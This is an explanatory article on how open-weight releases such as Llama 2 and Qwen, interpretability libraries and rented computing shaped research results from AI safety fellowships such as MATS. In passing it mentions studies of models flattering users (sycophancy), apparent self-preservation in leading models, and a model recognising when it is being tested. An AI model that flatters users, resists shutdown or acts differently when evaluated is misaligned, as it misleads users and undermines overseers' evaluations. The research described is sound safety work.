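# How open-weight models, interpretability software and cheap computing shaped breakthrough results from AI safety fellowships

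## The fellowships, the models and the claim about timing

On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download (Meta, 2023). By 9 August, a fellow at MATS, a research programme for newcomers to AI safety, had published two blog posts on steering Llama 2, which means changing its behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally.

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Fellows published several of the most cited results from the field's fellowships soon after a model, a piece of software or affordable rented computing became available. One explanation is timing, meaning that important questions had just become easy to answer and fellows answered them before other people did.

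### How a fellowship works

A fellowship in this field is a funded programme of a few months in which newcomers do research under a mentor. Each intake is called a cohort. MATS, which began as the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, is now one of the larger fellowships. When recruiting for summer 2026, it counted 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over the previous four years.

The Summer 2023 cohort, which produced the Llama 2 posts, had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, according to MATS. Fellows trained remotely for four weeks and then did research in Berkeley, California, for eight, with a four-month extension phase. About a third of the projects dealt with evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, and about a fifth with mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. An explanation based only on interpretability projects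 therefore leaves out most of the cohort's work.

The format has changed since then. In Winter 2024 MATS introduced research managers, who checked in with fellows every week and reported to mentors. The autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. For the twelve-week cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. These are current terms, so they are weak evidence of what a fellow could spend in 2023.

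MATS accepts applications from anyone aged 18 or over and does not require experience in AI safety. Its selection process may include interviews, coding assessments and work tests, depending on the mentor, so "newcomer" means someone new to AI safety, though not necessarily to programming or research.

Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Neel Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors mainly through MATS. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said he takes on eight fellows roughly every six months, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. The fellows write the code, which Nanda often does not read. He helps them prioritise and contributes what researchers call taste, a sense of which problems are worth choosing and which experiments would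 settle them. This matters for any argument about timing because mentors supply the kind of judgement needed to notice that a question has just become answerable.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time, remote version of the same idea and lasts three months. For spring 2026 it listed more than 130 projects, most requiring 5 to 20 hours a week, and did not require research experience. Mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week on it. SPAR fits the description "funded programme" only loosely because it was a volunteer programme in 2024, although an earlier SPAR website offered mentors money for computing if they needed it.

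The available hours limit what either programme can attempt. A MATS fellow works 480 hours over 12 weeks, at 40 hours a week. For a 13-week SPAR project, the total is between 65 and 260 hours. Extensions help, but fellows and mentors still have good reason to choose questions they can answer in a few hundred hours.

### What it means to hold a model's weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. It calculates each prediction using billions of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text a user types in. The smallest version of Llama 2 has about seven billion weights.

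Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular text. When the same model is given different questions, its weights stay the same but its activations differ. Understanding how a model arrived at a particular answer requires looking at the activations, because the weights alone do not show which parts of the calculation mattered for that text.

Llama 2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and it does its calculation in layers. The seven-billion version has 32. For each token the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads that vector, computes something from it (and from the vectors of earlier tokens), and adds the result back:

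vector after the layer = vector before the layer + the layer's output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Since each layer only adds to it, a researcher can add a vector too. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) does this with steering vectors, which are average differences in residual-stream activations between examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not.

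None of this is possible for a person who can reach a model only through its maker's interface. The user sends text, the company's computers run the model, and text comes back, but the user never sees the activations. A person who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented hardware, stop the calculation at any layer, copy or overwrite the activations, and train the model further. Some companies do let customers train a model through the interface, but the customers still can't see the activations.

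The second of the two blog posts, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, used both kinds of access. Its author, the MATS fellow Nina Rimsky, read and changed activations inside the chat version of Llama 2. Rimsky used Claude 2 and GPT-4, stronger models with private weights, only through their interfaces, to score Llama 2's answers for truthfulness. In the comments, a reader asked whether Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, could compute a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and subtract it from Claude, an experiment that required access to Claude's weights.

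### The timing claim

Nanda credits much of his career to timing. Asked in the 80,000 Hours interview how he had done so much by age 26, he said it was "mostly luck" and that he had got into mechanistic interpretability "at the right time", when there was a lot of excitement but the field was tiny. In a small field that is growing fast, he said, a person can quickly become one of the most experienced people for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. He also recalled an argument he had heard while deciding whether to work on AI safety, that now that GPT-3 existed, "we can just actually do interesting things that we couldn't previously do".

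Nanda's opinion deserves some weight because he mentored several of the projects that the timing explanation is meant to cover and has supervised about 50 junior researchers. But he is one person for whom things went well, and the interview doesn't compare him with people who entered the field in the same years and achieved less. Besides luck, he credited being good at taking and making opportunities. He was also talking about a four-year career, while the claim about fellowships concerns single experiments that took weeks or months.

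For single experiments the explanation has to be more specific. It comes to four linked propositions:

1. A new input (a model, a software library, cheaper computing) made a question cheap to answer.
2. The question mattered.
3. Fellows were placed to answer it early.
4. The chance then shrank.

The explanation needs all four. If the question did not matter, the fellows only answered a trivial question quickly. If the opportunity did not shrink over time, a cohort arriving a year later could have done just as well.

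Three terms make the propositions easier to check. The *last missing input* is the model, tool or resource whose arrival made an experiment possible when everything else it needed was already available. The *window* is the period in which a question takes few resources to answer but nobody has published the answer. The *lag* is the time from the arrival of the last missing input to the first public result. If Llama 2 was the last missing input for Rimsky's experiments, the lag was under 22 days, because the post of 9 August was a follow-up to an earlier one. The formal paper by Rimsky and colleagues came out in December, about five months after Llama 2. Comparisons between projects therefore have to use the same end point, and the first public post is the better choice because other researchers could build on it from that day.

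#### Did the new input make the question cheap?

Testing the claim about timing requires checking what researchers already had. It would count against the claim if an equivalent model or tool had already been available for a year, or if fellows spent most of their time building what the new release supposedly gave them. A long delay between the release and the result would also count against it, because if a question stays open for a year after the last input arrives, researchers were missing something else, perhaps the idea.

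Llama 2 supports the claim about timing less clearly than the dates suggest. The first post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, used the base version of the model, before any training as a chat assistant. Meta had already been giving out an earlier model, Llama 1, and IT-Online (2023) reported the company's count of more than 100,000 requests for access. Fellows in the same cohort could get it, since two of the papers that MATS lists for Summer 2023 trained Llama 1 further. The first experiment could probably have run on Llama 1 too, so Llama 2 mainly made it more convenient. The second post depended more on Llama 2 because it needed a chat model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (a method that rewards answers people prefer), and Meta released one as part of Llama 2.

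#### Did the question matter?

Citations are the obvious measure, and they vary widely within a single cohort. For Summer 2023, MATS lists 1,062 citations for one interpretability paper and six for another. The first is about sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features that people can often interpret. The second is about how a model learns to continue common German phrases.

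Citation counts partly reflect how cheap an experiment is to run, because a cheap experiment is also cheap to repeat, extend and use as a baseline, and each of those produces a citation. A result that nobody needed can therefore be cited often. A better sign that a question mattered is that people still rely on the answer after the model it came from is out of date. If interest in a finding disappeared once the next model arrived, that would count against this part of the explanation.

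#### Were fellows placed to answer it early?

Publication dates can settle some of this. If university groups or company teams regularly published the same findings first or in the same week, fellows had no special position and were part of a general rush.

Author lists complicate the claim that fellows were well placed. The paper by Rimsky and colleagues has six authors, three of whom gave MATS as an affiliation. Two others were at Anthropic, including Rimsky's mentor, Evan Hubinger, and one was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. If mentors spotted the openings and fellows carried out the work, then fellows were well placed partly because they had well-placed mentors, and the credit for good timing belongs to the pairing of fellows with mentors.

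All 60 fellows of summer 2023 could have downloaded Llama 2 in July, but only a few produced well-known work with it. Access may have been necessary for those results, but it does not explain why only those few fellows got them.

#### Did the chance shrink?

This is the hardest of the four to test, because programmes grow and their totals rise whatever happens to any particular question. When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS reported more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. For summer 2027, it reports more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations. These figures don't show whether good questions are running out, because they would look much the same if the easy questions about one model or method had gone and new releases had opened others.

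Comparing early and late projects that used the same model and method would help show whether the chance to find important results shrank over time. If fellows who picked up Llama 2 a year after its release found results of similar importance for similar effort, the chance had not shrunk, but it had if the later projects took more effort or only added details to earlier findings.

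## What researchers can do once a model's weights are public

How much easier a new model makes a question to study depends on how much of the model its developer releases. Developers offer roughly four levels of access, and each allows experiments that the previous level doesn't. Sycophancy, which Rimsky studied in Llama 2, is the example throughout because researchers can test for it at every level.

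### From text to weights

The most basic thing a researcher can do is send the model text and read its reply, which is enough to test whether it is sycophantic. For example, the researcher can ask for the capital of Australia twice, adding "I think it's Canberra" the first time and "I think it's Sydney" the second. The researcher then does the same with a few hundred other questions and counts how often the answer follows the suggestion.

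A good deal of safety research requires only sending a model text and reading its replies. Nanda has described supervising a project on apparent self-preservation in leading models that began with simple text experiments, which turned out to be enough to answer the question. The most capable models are also usually closed, so text may be the only way to observe their newest behaviours. Public weights did little for projects of this kind, so if timing explains their success, some other input must have mattered, such as the release of the closed model itself.

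The second level adds output probabilities. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some companies' interfaces return these numbers, usually for only the likeliest few tokens. A researcher can then measure pressure that never shows up in the answer:

shift = log(p(Sydney) / p(Canberra)) when the user suggests Sydney − log(p(Sydney) / p(Canberra)) when the user suggests Canberra

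A shift of zero means the suggestion made no difference. Suppose it raises the probability of "Sydney" from 5% to 40%, with "Canberra" taking the rest. Canberra is still the most likely answer, but the shift is about 2.5 in natural logarithms. A researcher who could see only the model's text would have to ask the same question about 100 times to estimate that 40% with a standard error of five percentage points. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would take about 10,000 attempts on average to appear once, which matters when the rare answer is dangerous.

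The next level of access is a fine-tuning service, where the company trains a copy of its model on example conversations the customer uploads. A researcher could train the copy to praise bad poems and then check whether it also starts agreeing with wrong sums. This tests whether sycophancy learned in one subject spreads to others. Prompting can't test this because it doesn't change the weights. But the company chooses which training methods to offer and can reject the examples.

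With the full weights, a researcher can find out where in the model the user's suggestion takes effect. The usual method is activation patching:

1. Run the model on the question with the suggestion "Canberra" and save the residual stream at the last token, after every layer.
2. Run it again with the suggestion "Sydney". After one chosen layer, replace the last token's vector with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the probability of each answer.
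4. Repeat for every layer.

If the researcher swaps the vector at an early layer, later layers can still carry the influence of the word "Sydney" from the earlier tokens to the last one. At a late layer, that influence has already reached the last token, so the saved vector overwrites it and the model answers as it did in the first run. The layers where the result changes are the ones that bring the suggestion to the last token.

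Public weights also make results easier to check. If a company changes or retires a model that outsiders can only use through its interface, they can no longer repeat their experiments on it. Downloaded weights stay the same, and a researcher who alters them can usually publish the altered version for others to test.

Even a model's full weights don't show how it was trained. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, are open source in this sense. Researchers can search their training text for sycophantic conversations, or compare copies saved during training to see when a behaviour appeared. Few developers release this much. None of the sixteen notable open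 releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

### What makes a release useful

A model is useful for safety research only if it shows behavior worth explaining. Pythia was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, so it hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests. Researchers who want to study refusal, or flattery encouraged by human feedback, need a chat model.

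Researchers can more easily tell what chat training changed in a model if the developer also publishes the base version from before that training. If a researcher finds the same internal pattern in both versions, chat training did not create it. Meta released both versions of Llama 2, but OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 without a base version.

A model's size determines who can experiment on it. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and one with 27 billion takes up 54, so either fits on a single rented 80-gigabyte graphics card. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. When a model family comes in several sizes, a fellow can debug an experiment on a small model, then repeat it on a larger one to see whether the effect grows.

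Licences have mattered less to fellows than to companies. According to Lambert, DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0, both of which are permissive. Other models come with conditions. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to it and earn more than $20 million, which is unlikely to affect any fellow. The terms for the first three generations of Gemma were more awkward because they let Google restrict use remotely. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these conditions.

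The last property is how close the model comes to the best closed models. A finding about a weak model may not hold for a strong one, and some behaviours appear only in strong models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the date a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score on a combined index and the date the open model's weights became public. The largest version of Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Mozilla found a similar gap of about 4.4 months, using data on how long a task models can complete.

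These delays give a rough idea of how long only company researchers can study a given kind of model. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, 130 days before R1 came out in January 2025. It was a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, but OpenAI did not show users the raw steps. For four months, outsiders could neither read o1's full reasoning nor examine its activations. R1 then let them do both with a comparable model. But scores don't capture everything a researcher might care about, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

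### The releases that mattered

In the table below, most of the months before 2026 come from Lambert's timeline, and the exact days in early 2026 come from *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

| Release | Developer | Date | What researchers could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | April 2023 | Compare models of many sizes, and stages of training, on the same public data |
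| Llama 2 | Meta | 18 July 2023 | Look inside a major developer's chat model and compare it with its base version |
| Qwen | Alibaba | August 2023 | Repeat such experiments on another developer's base and chat models |
| Gemma | Google | February 2024 | Study small chat models, with about two and seven billion weights, from a company that also makes closed ones |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | Rerun Llama 2 experiments on a much stronger model of similar size |
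| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | Test one finding at seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Read a strong reasoning model's full written steps alongside its activations |
| R1 distilled versions | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Do the same with models small enough for one graphics card |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | Switch written reasoning on and off in the same model |
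| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | From 15 February 2026 | Study a 27-billion-weight model that scores level with GPT-5 on medium effort |
| Gemma 4 | Google | April 2026 | Check results on a second strong small family, under a permissive licence |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | Look inside a model about three months behind the best closed one |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | Look inside a European model with a trillion weights |
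| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | Look inside a model about two months behind the best closed one |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | Look inside the highest-scoring US open-weight model |

The score for Qwen3.5 comes from Artificial Analysis's *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). DeepSeek made the distilled versions of R1 by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on text generated by R1. The distilled versions suited fellows better than R1, which has 671 billion weights.

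The release of R1 supports the timing explanation more strongly than the release of Llama 3 does. R1 let outsiders study a subject they had hardly been able to study before. Llama 3 was mostly an upgrade and probably wasn't the last thing researchers needed for many results, since they could already have studied refusal, for example, in Llama 2.

Recent releases are also harder to credit with any particular result because there are so many of them. Raschka counted ten notable ones between 27 January and 17 February 2026. *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, contrasts this with earlier years, when most people were still doing research on Llama 2 as Llama 3 came out and welcomed the update. Today a new model competes with at least eight established ones. When researchers could use any of several models for an experiment, one more release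 rarely makes that experiment possible.

### Why several families help

Researchers can check whether a pattern appears in more than one model family, which is a set of models from one developer that share a design and most of their training. A pattern found in a single family may come from something peculiar to it, such as how it splits text into tokens or an unusual batch of training conversations. That explanation is less likely if the pattern also appears in other companies' models. The fellowship study of refusal that followed Llama 2's release tested 13 chat models for this reason.

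Researchers can also learn from a method that fails on some models. If a steering vector for sycophancy works in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, they can look for how Qwen's training differed, a comparison they couldn't make with only one model family.

Model families with different names can still be related, though. An R1 distilled version built on Qwen2.5 is a Qwen model with further training, so finding the same pattern in both is weak evidence that it is general. Developers also train on much of the same public web text, and some train on answers from other companies' models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Chinese developers slowed down after OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to train on their models' answers. That suggests some of them had relied on those answers, and two such families could have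 learned the same pattern from the same closed model.

Researchers also have to format conversations differently for each model family, because each marks the turns in its own way. Nanda warns that the wrong format may make a model only slightly worse, so a researcher can corrupt the results without noticing. A fellow with a few hundred hours has to decide how many to spend checking for such errors.

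### Which families researchers recommend

In early September 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to use Qwen3 by default because each model could answer with or without written reasoning, the family came in a good range of sizes, and most of the models were dense. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so a researcher studying one also has to work out which parts were active. Nanda considered Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 decent when reasoning was not needed, and he had heard bad things about gpt-oss and Llama 4. He also warned that the best open model changes often.

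In late 2026, newer versions of Alibaba's Qwen models still look like the default. Lambert's October list of open-weight models used for research starts with Meta's OPT in 2022, and every entry after Llama 3.1 (July 2024) is a Qwen model, ending with Qwen3.5. The list doesn't rank the models, but Artificial Analysis gives a reason to choose Qwen. In April it named Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 the best open families below 32 billion weights. Qwen3.5's 27-billion-weight version scored 42 on its index, and Gemma 4's 31-billion-weight version scored 39. Both families come in several sizes, with and without reasoning.

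The first open model in the newer Qwen3.6 series was released on 16 April, according to Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.6 Open vs Opus 4.7 vs Gemma 4* (2026). It is a mixture of experts with 35 billion weights, of which about three billion are active for each token, so it is fast to run but less convenient to analyze. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news feed relays a Hugging Face report that Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes on the company's model-sharing site in its first month. Likes come from all kinds of users, so they are poor evidence of what interpretability researchers prefer.

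A Qwen model of 27 billion weights or fewer is a sensible first choice for a fellow starting now, and Gemma 4 can be used to check whether a result generalizes. For questions about training, a better fit than either is Ai2's Olmo 3, a reasoning model from November 2025 with public data and code. An older model can still be the right choice for building on earlier results, because the comparison is cleaner when the model stays the same.

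### How secure the supply is

If research depends mainly on one Chinese company's models, it matters whether that company will keep releasing them and who could replace it. Several Western developers still publish weights, including Google, Amazon and the French company Mistral, which put its trillion-parameter Large 4 on Hugging Face in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Lambert also lists Nvidia's Nemotron models and Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has a custom licence. Mozilla noted in September that politicians in Washington had debated banning open weights and decided against it.

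China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) (Announcement No. 48), excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The controls would therefore not affect weights that researchers have already downloaded, which no export rule could restrict in practice.

New releases, by contrast, can fall under the controls if they contain restricted technology, but open-source exports would qualify for automatic licences, granted more or less on filing, according to Xie and Huang's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November.

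So far the process has been quick. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases by 22 October, six days after the announcement. Its source was a social media account that is affiliated with the state broadcaster and has an interest in making the rules look harmless. Moonshot's publication of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November is better evidence that releases have continued.

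The rules do give the government a way to slow or stop open releases. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The October draft fits that reading, since it favours open releases but requires them to go through a licensing system.

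Computing power may be the tighter limit. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Moonshot expects the gap to grow to a year or more in the worst case, if it loses access to that computing entirely. It also said that Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, partly because of safeguards against training on the answers of other companies' models.

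If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models altogether, researchers would lose less than the number of Chinese models suggests. When Amazon released Ergo, it was 175 days behind the best closed models, and Raschka puts the leading Chinese and US open models about three months apart. Among models small enough for one graphics card, Gemma 4 was only three points behind Qwen3.5 in April. The greater loss would be in researchers' ability to check whether findings hold across different models, because new releases of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM would all end at once. A delay to Kimi would hardly affect most fellows, because it is too large for them to run, but they would miss new small models from Alibaba.

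## Libraries that made model internals easy to read and change

A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights can in principle read and change any activation, but needs code to do it. Hugging Face, whose site hosts most open-weight models, publishes a library called Transformers that runs them. People normally use it to generate text, and the program keeps the activations in memory only briefly during the calculation before discarding them.

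### The work before there were libraries

Transformers runs on PyTorch, a general toolkit for neural networks. PyTorch offers hooks, which are pieces of the researcher's own code that run whenever a chosen part of the model runs. Changing one vector in the residual stream with a hook takes five steps:

1. Read the model's source code to find the name of the layer.
2. Write a function that receives the layer's output and changes the right numbers in it.
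3. Attach the function to the layer.
4. Convert the text to tokens and run the model.
5. Detach the function, because otherwise it will alter every later run too.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows a program that runs Llama-3.1-8B on one sentence about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre. At one layer, the program replaces the vector for "Louvre" with the vector for "Colosseum", and the model then places the Louvre in Rome. The whole program, including the code that loads the model, is 25 lines.

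An experienced programmer can quickly write code to read or change a model's internals, but may have to rewrite it for the next model. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, points out that the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. In some architectures a layer returns a single block of numbers, and in others it returns a bundle with that block as the first item. Code for one architecture can therefore crash on another or change the wrong numbers.

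Storing activations is also difficult because there are so many of them. In the smallest Llama 2, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token at each of 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that takes about 262 kilobytes per token. A thousand texts of a thousand tokens would fill about 262 gigabytes, so the researcher has to decide in advance which layers and tokens to keep.

### TransformerLens

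Anthropic studied model internals with a tool called Garcon, which outsiders could not use. After Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", according to his note on the TransformerLens project page. There was good software for using and training models but very little for examining them. In 2022 he wrote his own library, EasyTransformer, with an interface inspired by Garcon. It was later renamed TransformerLens.

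The original TransformerLens rebuilt each supported model in one common design and loaded the developer's weights into it. Every activation in that design has a hook point, an access point with a fixed name. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` refers to the residual stream just before the first layer in both GPT-2 and Llama.

Researchers use these names with two main commands. `run_with_cache` runs the model on a text and returns all the activations, labelled by name. `run_with_hooks` takes a name and a short function, replaces that activation with the function's result during the run, and removes the function afterwards.

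The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* combines the two commands in an activation patching experiment on GPT-2 small. In the original sentence, John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the next word should be "John". In the altered sentence, John gives the milk, so the next word should be "Mary". The model's raw score for "John" minus its raw score for "Mary" is 4.276 for the original sentence and −2.738 for the altered one, so the model favors the correct name in both.

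The researcher then saves the residual stream from the original sentence with `run_with_cache` and uses `run_with_hooks` to patch the saved vectors into the altered sentence, one at a time. This is the method from the Canberra and Sydney example, applied to every token as well as every layer. After each patch, the researcher calculates how much of the original preference has come back:

share recovered = (patched difference − altered difference) / (original difference − altered difference)

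A share of 0 means the saved vector made no difference, and a share of 1 means it fully restored the preference for "John". GPT-2 small has 12 layers and the sentence has about 17 tokens, so the experiment needs roughly 200 short runs. In the early layers, only the token for the second mention of a name matters. Layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the last token, where the model uses it to predict the answer. The patching code is a short loop, and a researcher can reuse it on another supported model by changing little more than the model's name.

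The drawback of the common design was that somebody had to reimplement every new architecture inside the library. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the biggest pain point of the earlier versions and says that support for new models lagged behind the field. The delay affects how to measure a window, because a fellow who could write hooks could start on a new model the day its weights came out, while a fellow who depended on TransformerLens had to wait for the library update.

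TransformerLens was harder to use with large models. It had to convert the weights to its own format, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured about 21 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 6 seconds in their own library. Once the model had loaded, patching took about the same time in both. Memory was a more serious limit than speed. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.4.1 cut the memory needed for loading by almost half. Before that update, loading could run out of memory even on hardware that could run the model. In September 2025 Nanda still recommended TransformerLens mainly for models with up to nine billion weights.

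TransformerLens 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026 and no longer depends on reimplementing models. Its new component, TransformerBridge, keeps Hugging Face's version of the model and adds the standard access points through an adapter for each architecture. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families, while version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. According to the project page, it now supports more than 50 architecture families. Most old code still runs, but at launch TransformerBridge lacked the old option for spreading a model over several graphics cards. According to the migration guide, the developers were still working out how to do this.

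The project relies on very few people, so how soon a model became easy to study could depend on whether one maintainer had time that month. Bryce Meyer designed version 3 but had to step back before it was finished. A proposal on Manifund, a website for funding small projects, had budgeted $10,000 for his work on the new design. Larson, a software engineer who had only been contributing since autumn 2025, took over as main maintainer in February 2026.

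### nnsight and NDIF

Researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere built nnsight, which has worked on the original Hugging Face models from the start. In the main example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the text "The truth is the" and sets three neurons, each a single number inside a layer, to 10 at the last token. This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, such as from "truth" to "lie".

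With standard hooks the change takes six lines: two to write the function and one each to attach it, convert the text to tokens, run the model and detach the function. With nnsight it takes three, which look roughly like this:

```
with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    layer.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

The first line opens a block of code that does not run yet. The second is written like an ordinary instruction to set some numbers to 10, but nnsight only records it. The third marks the model's output to be kept.

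By the end of the block, nnsight has built an intervention graph, which records every operation the researcher requested and which activations each one reads or changes. The software then attaches hooks to the model, runs it with the added operations, removes the hooks and returns the saved values. It deletes other values from memory as soon as no later step uses them. The graph can't contain loops, so a researcher can't use an activation from a late layer to change an earlier one in the same run.

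Being able to run the graph on someone else's computer is more useful than saving three lines or shortening the Louvre program from 25 lines to 19. If the researcher adds `remote=True` to the first line, nnsight sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service supported by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large models loaded on its own graphics cards, runs the graph there and sends back only the saved values. Several people can use the same copy of a model because each person's changes apply only to their own run.

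Running experiments remotely through NDIF helps most with models that few fellows could run themselves. At two bytes per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 takes up 810 gigabytes, which is more than ten 80-gigabyte graphics cards can hold. NDIF gives out free access keys and lists Llama 3.1 models of various sizes and DeepSeek-R1 models as open to the public. In the developers' tests, running an experiment remotely was faster than on their own machine for models with three billion weights or more. The service covers only the models it hosts, and it can't give access to the internals of closed models such as Claude.

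nnsight kept each architecture's own names for its parts. Dumas, who gives MATS as an affiliation, wrote nnterp to add standard names on top of nnsight, so that the same code runs on more than 50 model variants. TransformerLens 3.0, released a few months later, has a similar design. People in fellowships built some of the inputs to their research, which complicates the timing explanation.

### Why so many papers still studied weak models

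Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked whether interpretability researchers had moved to stronger models as those came out, as we would expect if public weights were all they needed. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research. They removed everything published before 2019, papers without experiments, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or models other than transformers. That left 184 papers.

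For each paper, they recorded the largest model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing earns 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% still studied models that scored below 40%, while the smallest Llama 2 scored about 45% in Meta's own tests. The gap in size also grew. In 2019–2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

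Nnsight's developers conclude that a lack of capable open models can't fully explain the gap, and that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. If they are right, a researcher with a good question needs more than published weights, including software that works on the model and hardware that can run it.

Other explanations are possible. Research takes months to publish, so a paper from spring 2023 may report experiments from 2022, when there were fewer models to choose from. The 60.6% figure combines those papers with ones from 2024. The sample may also lean towards weak models, because a survey of techniques cites the papers that introduced them, and researchers often develop a technique on a small model first. Where a model had no MMLU result, the team estimated its score from those of similar-sized models.

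Many researchers also choose small models on purpose, so better software for large models would not have changed what they did. Small models are easier to take apart, and a new method is easier to check on a model that others already understand. The TransformerLens project page encourages newcomers to use small models, telling them that they can solve important open problems with one in a free online notebook. Its list of research done with the library includes a study of a transformer with only four layers.

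The survey can't show how much each of these reasons contributed. The case that missing software held research back is stronger where researchers wanted to study a large model and couldn't. *vLLM-Lens*, the 2026 announcement of a tool on the UK government's GitHub account, describes such a case. It cites work that found evaluation awareness (a model recognising when it is being tested) in the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models. The developers found that existing interpretability tools did not support models this large, could not spread them over several machines or were far too slow. The weights were public and the question was clear, so software was plausibly the only thing still missing. The developers were promoting their own tool, but the obstacles they list are specific and easy for others to check.

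### Ready-made research materials

Some research materials take far more work to produce than to use. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers showed to work on language models in 2023, are the main example. An autoencoder takes an activation vector x and calculates a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. It then uses f to rebuild an approximation of x, called x̂:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

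x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features in f)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty for using many features, scaled by λ. If training works, a feature may stand for, say, a topic or a tone of voice.

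One autoencoder covers one place in one model, so studying a whole model takes hundreds. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, August 2024) released more than 400 of them for Google's Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting the variants. The project used more than 20% as much computing as training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The activations for a single place in the nine-billion-weight model took up about 100 tebibytes. No fellow could have done this, but anyone can download the autoencoders instead of training their own.

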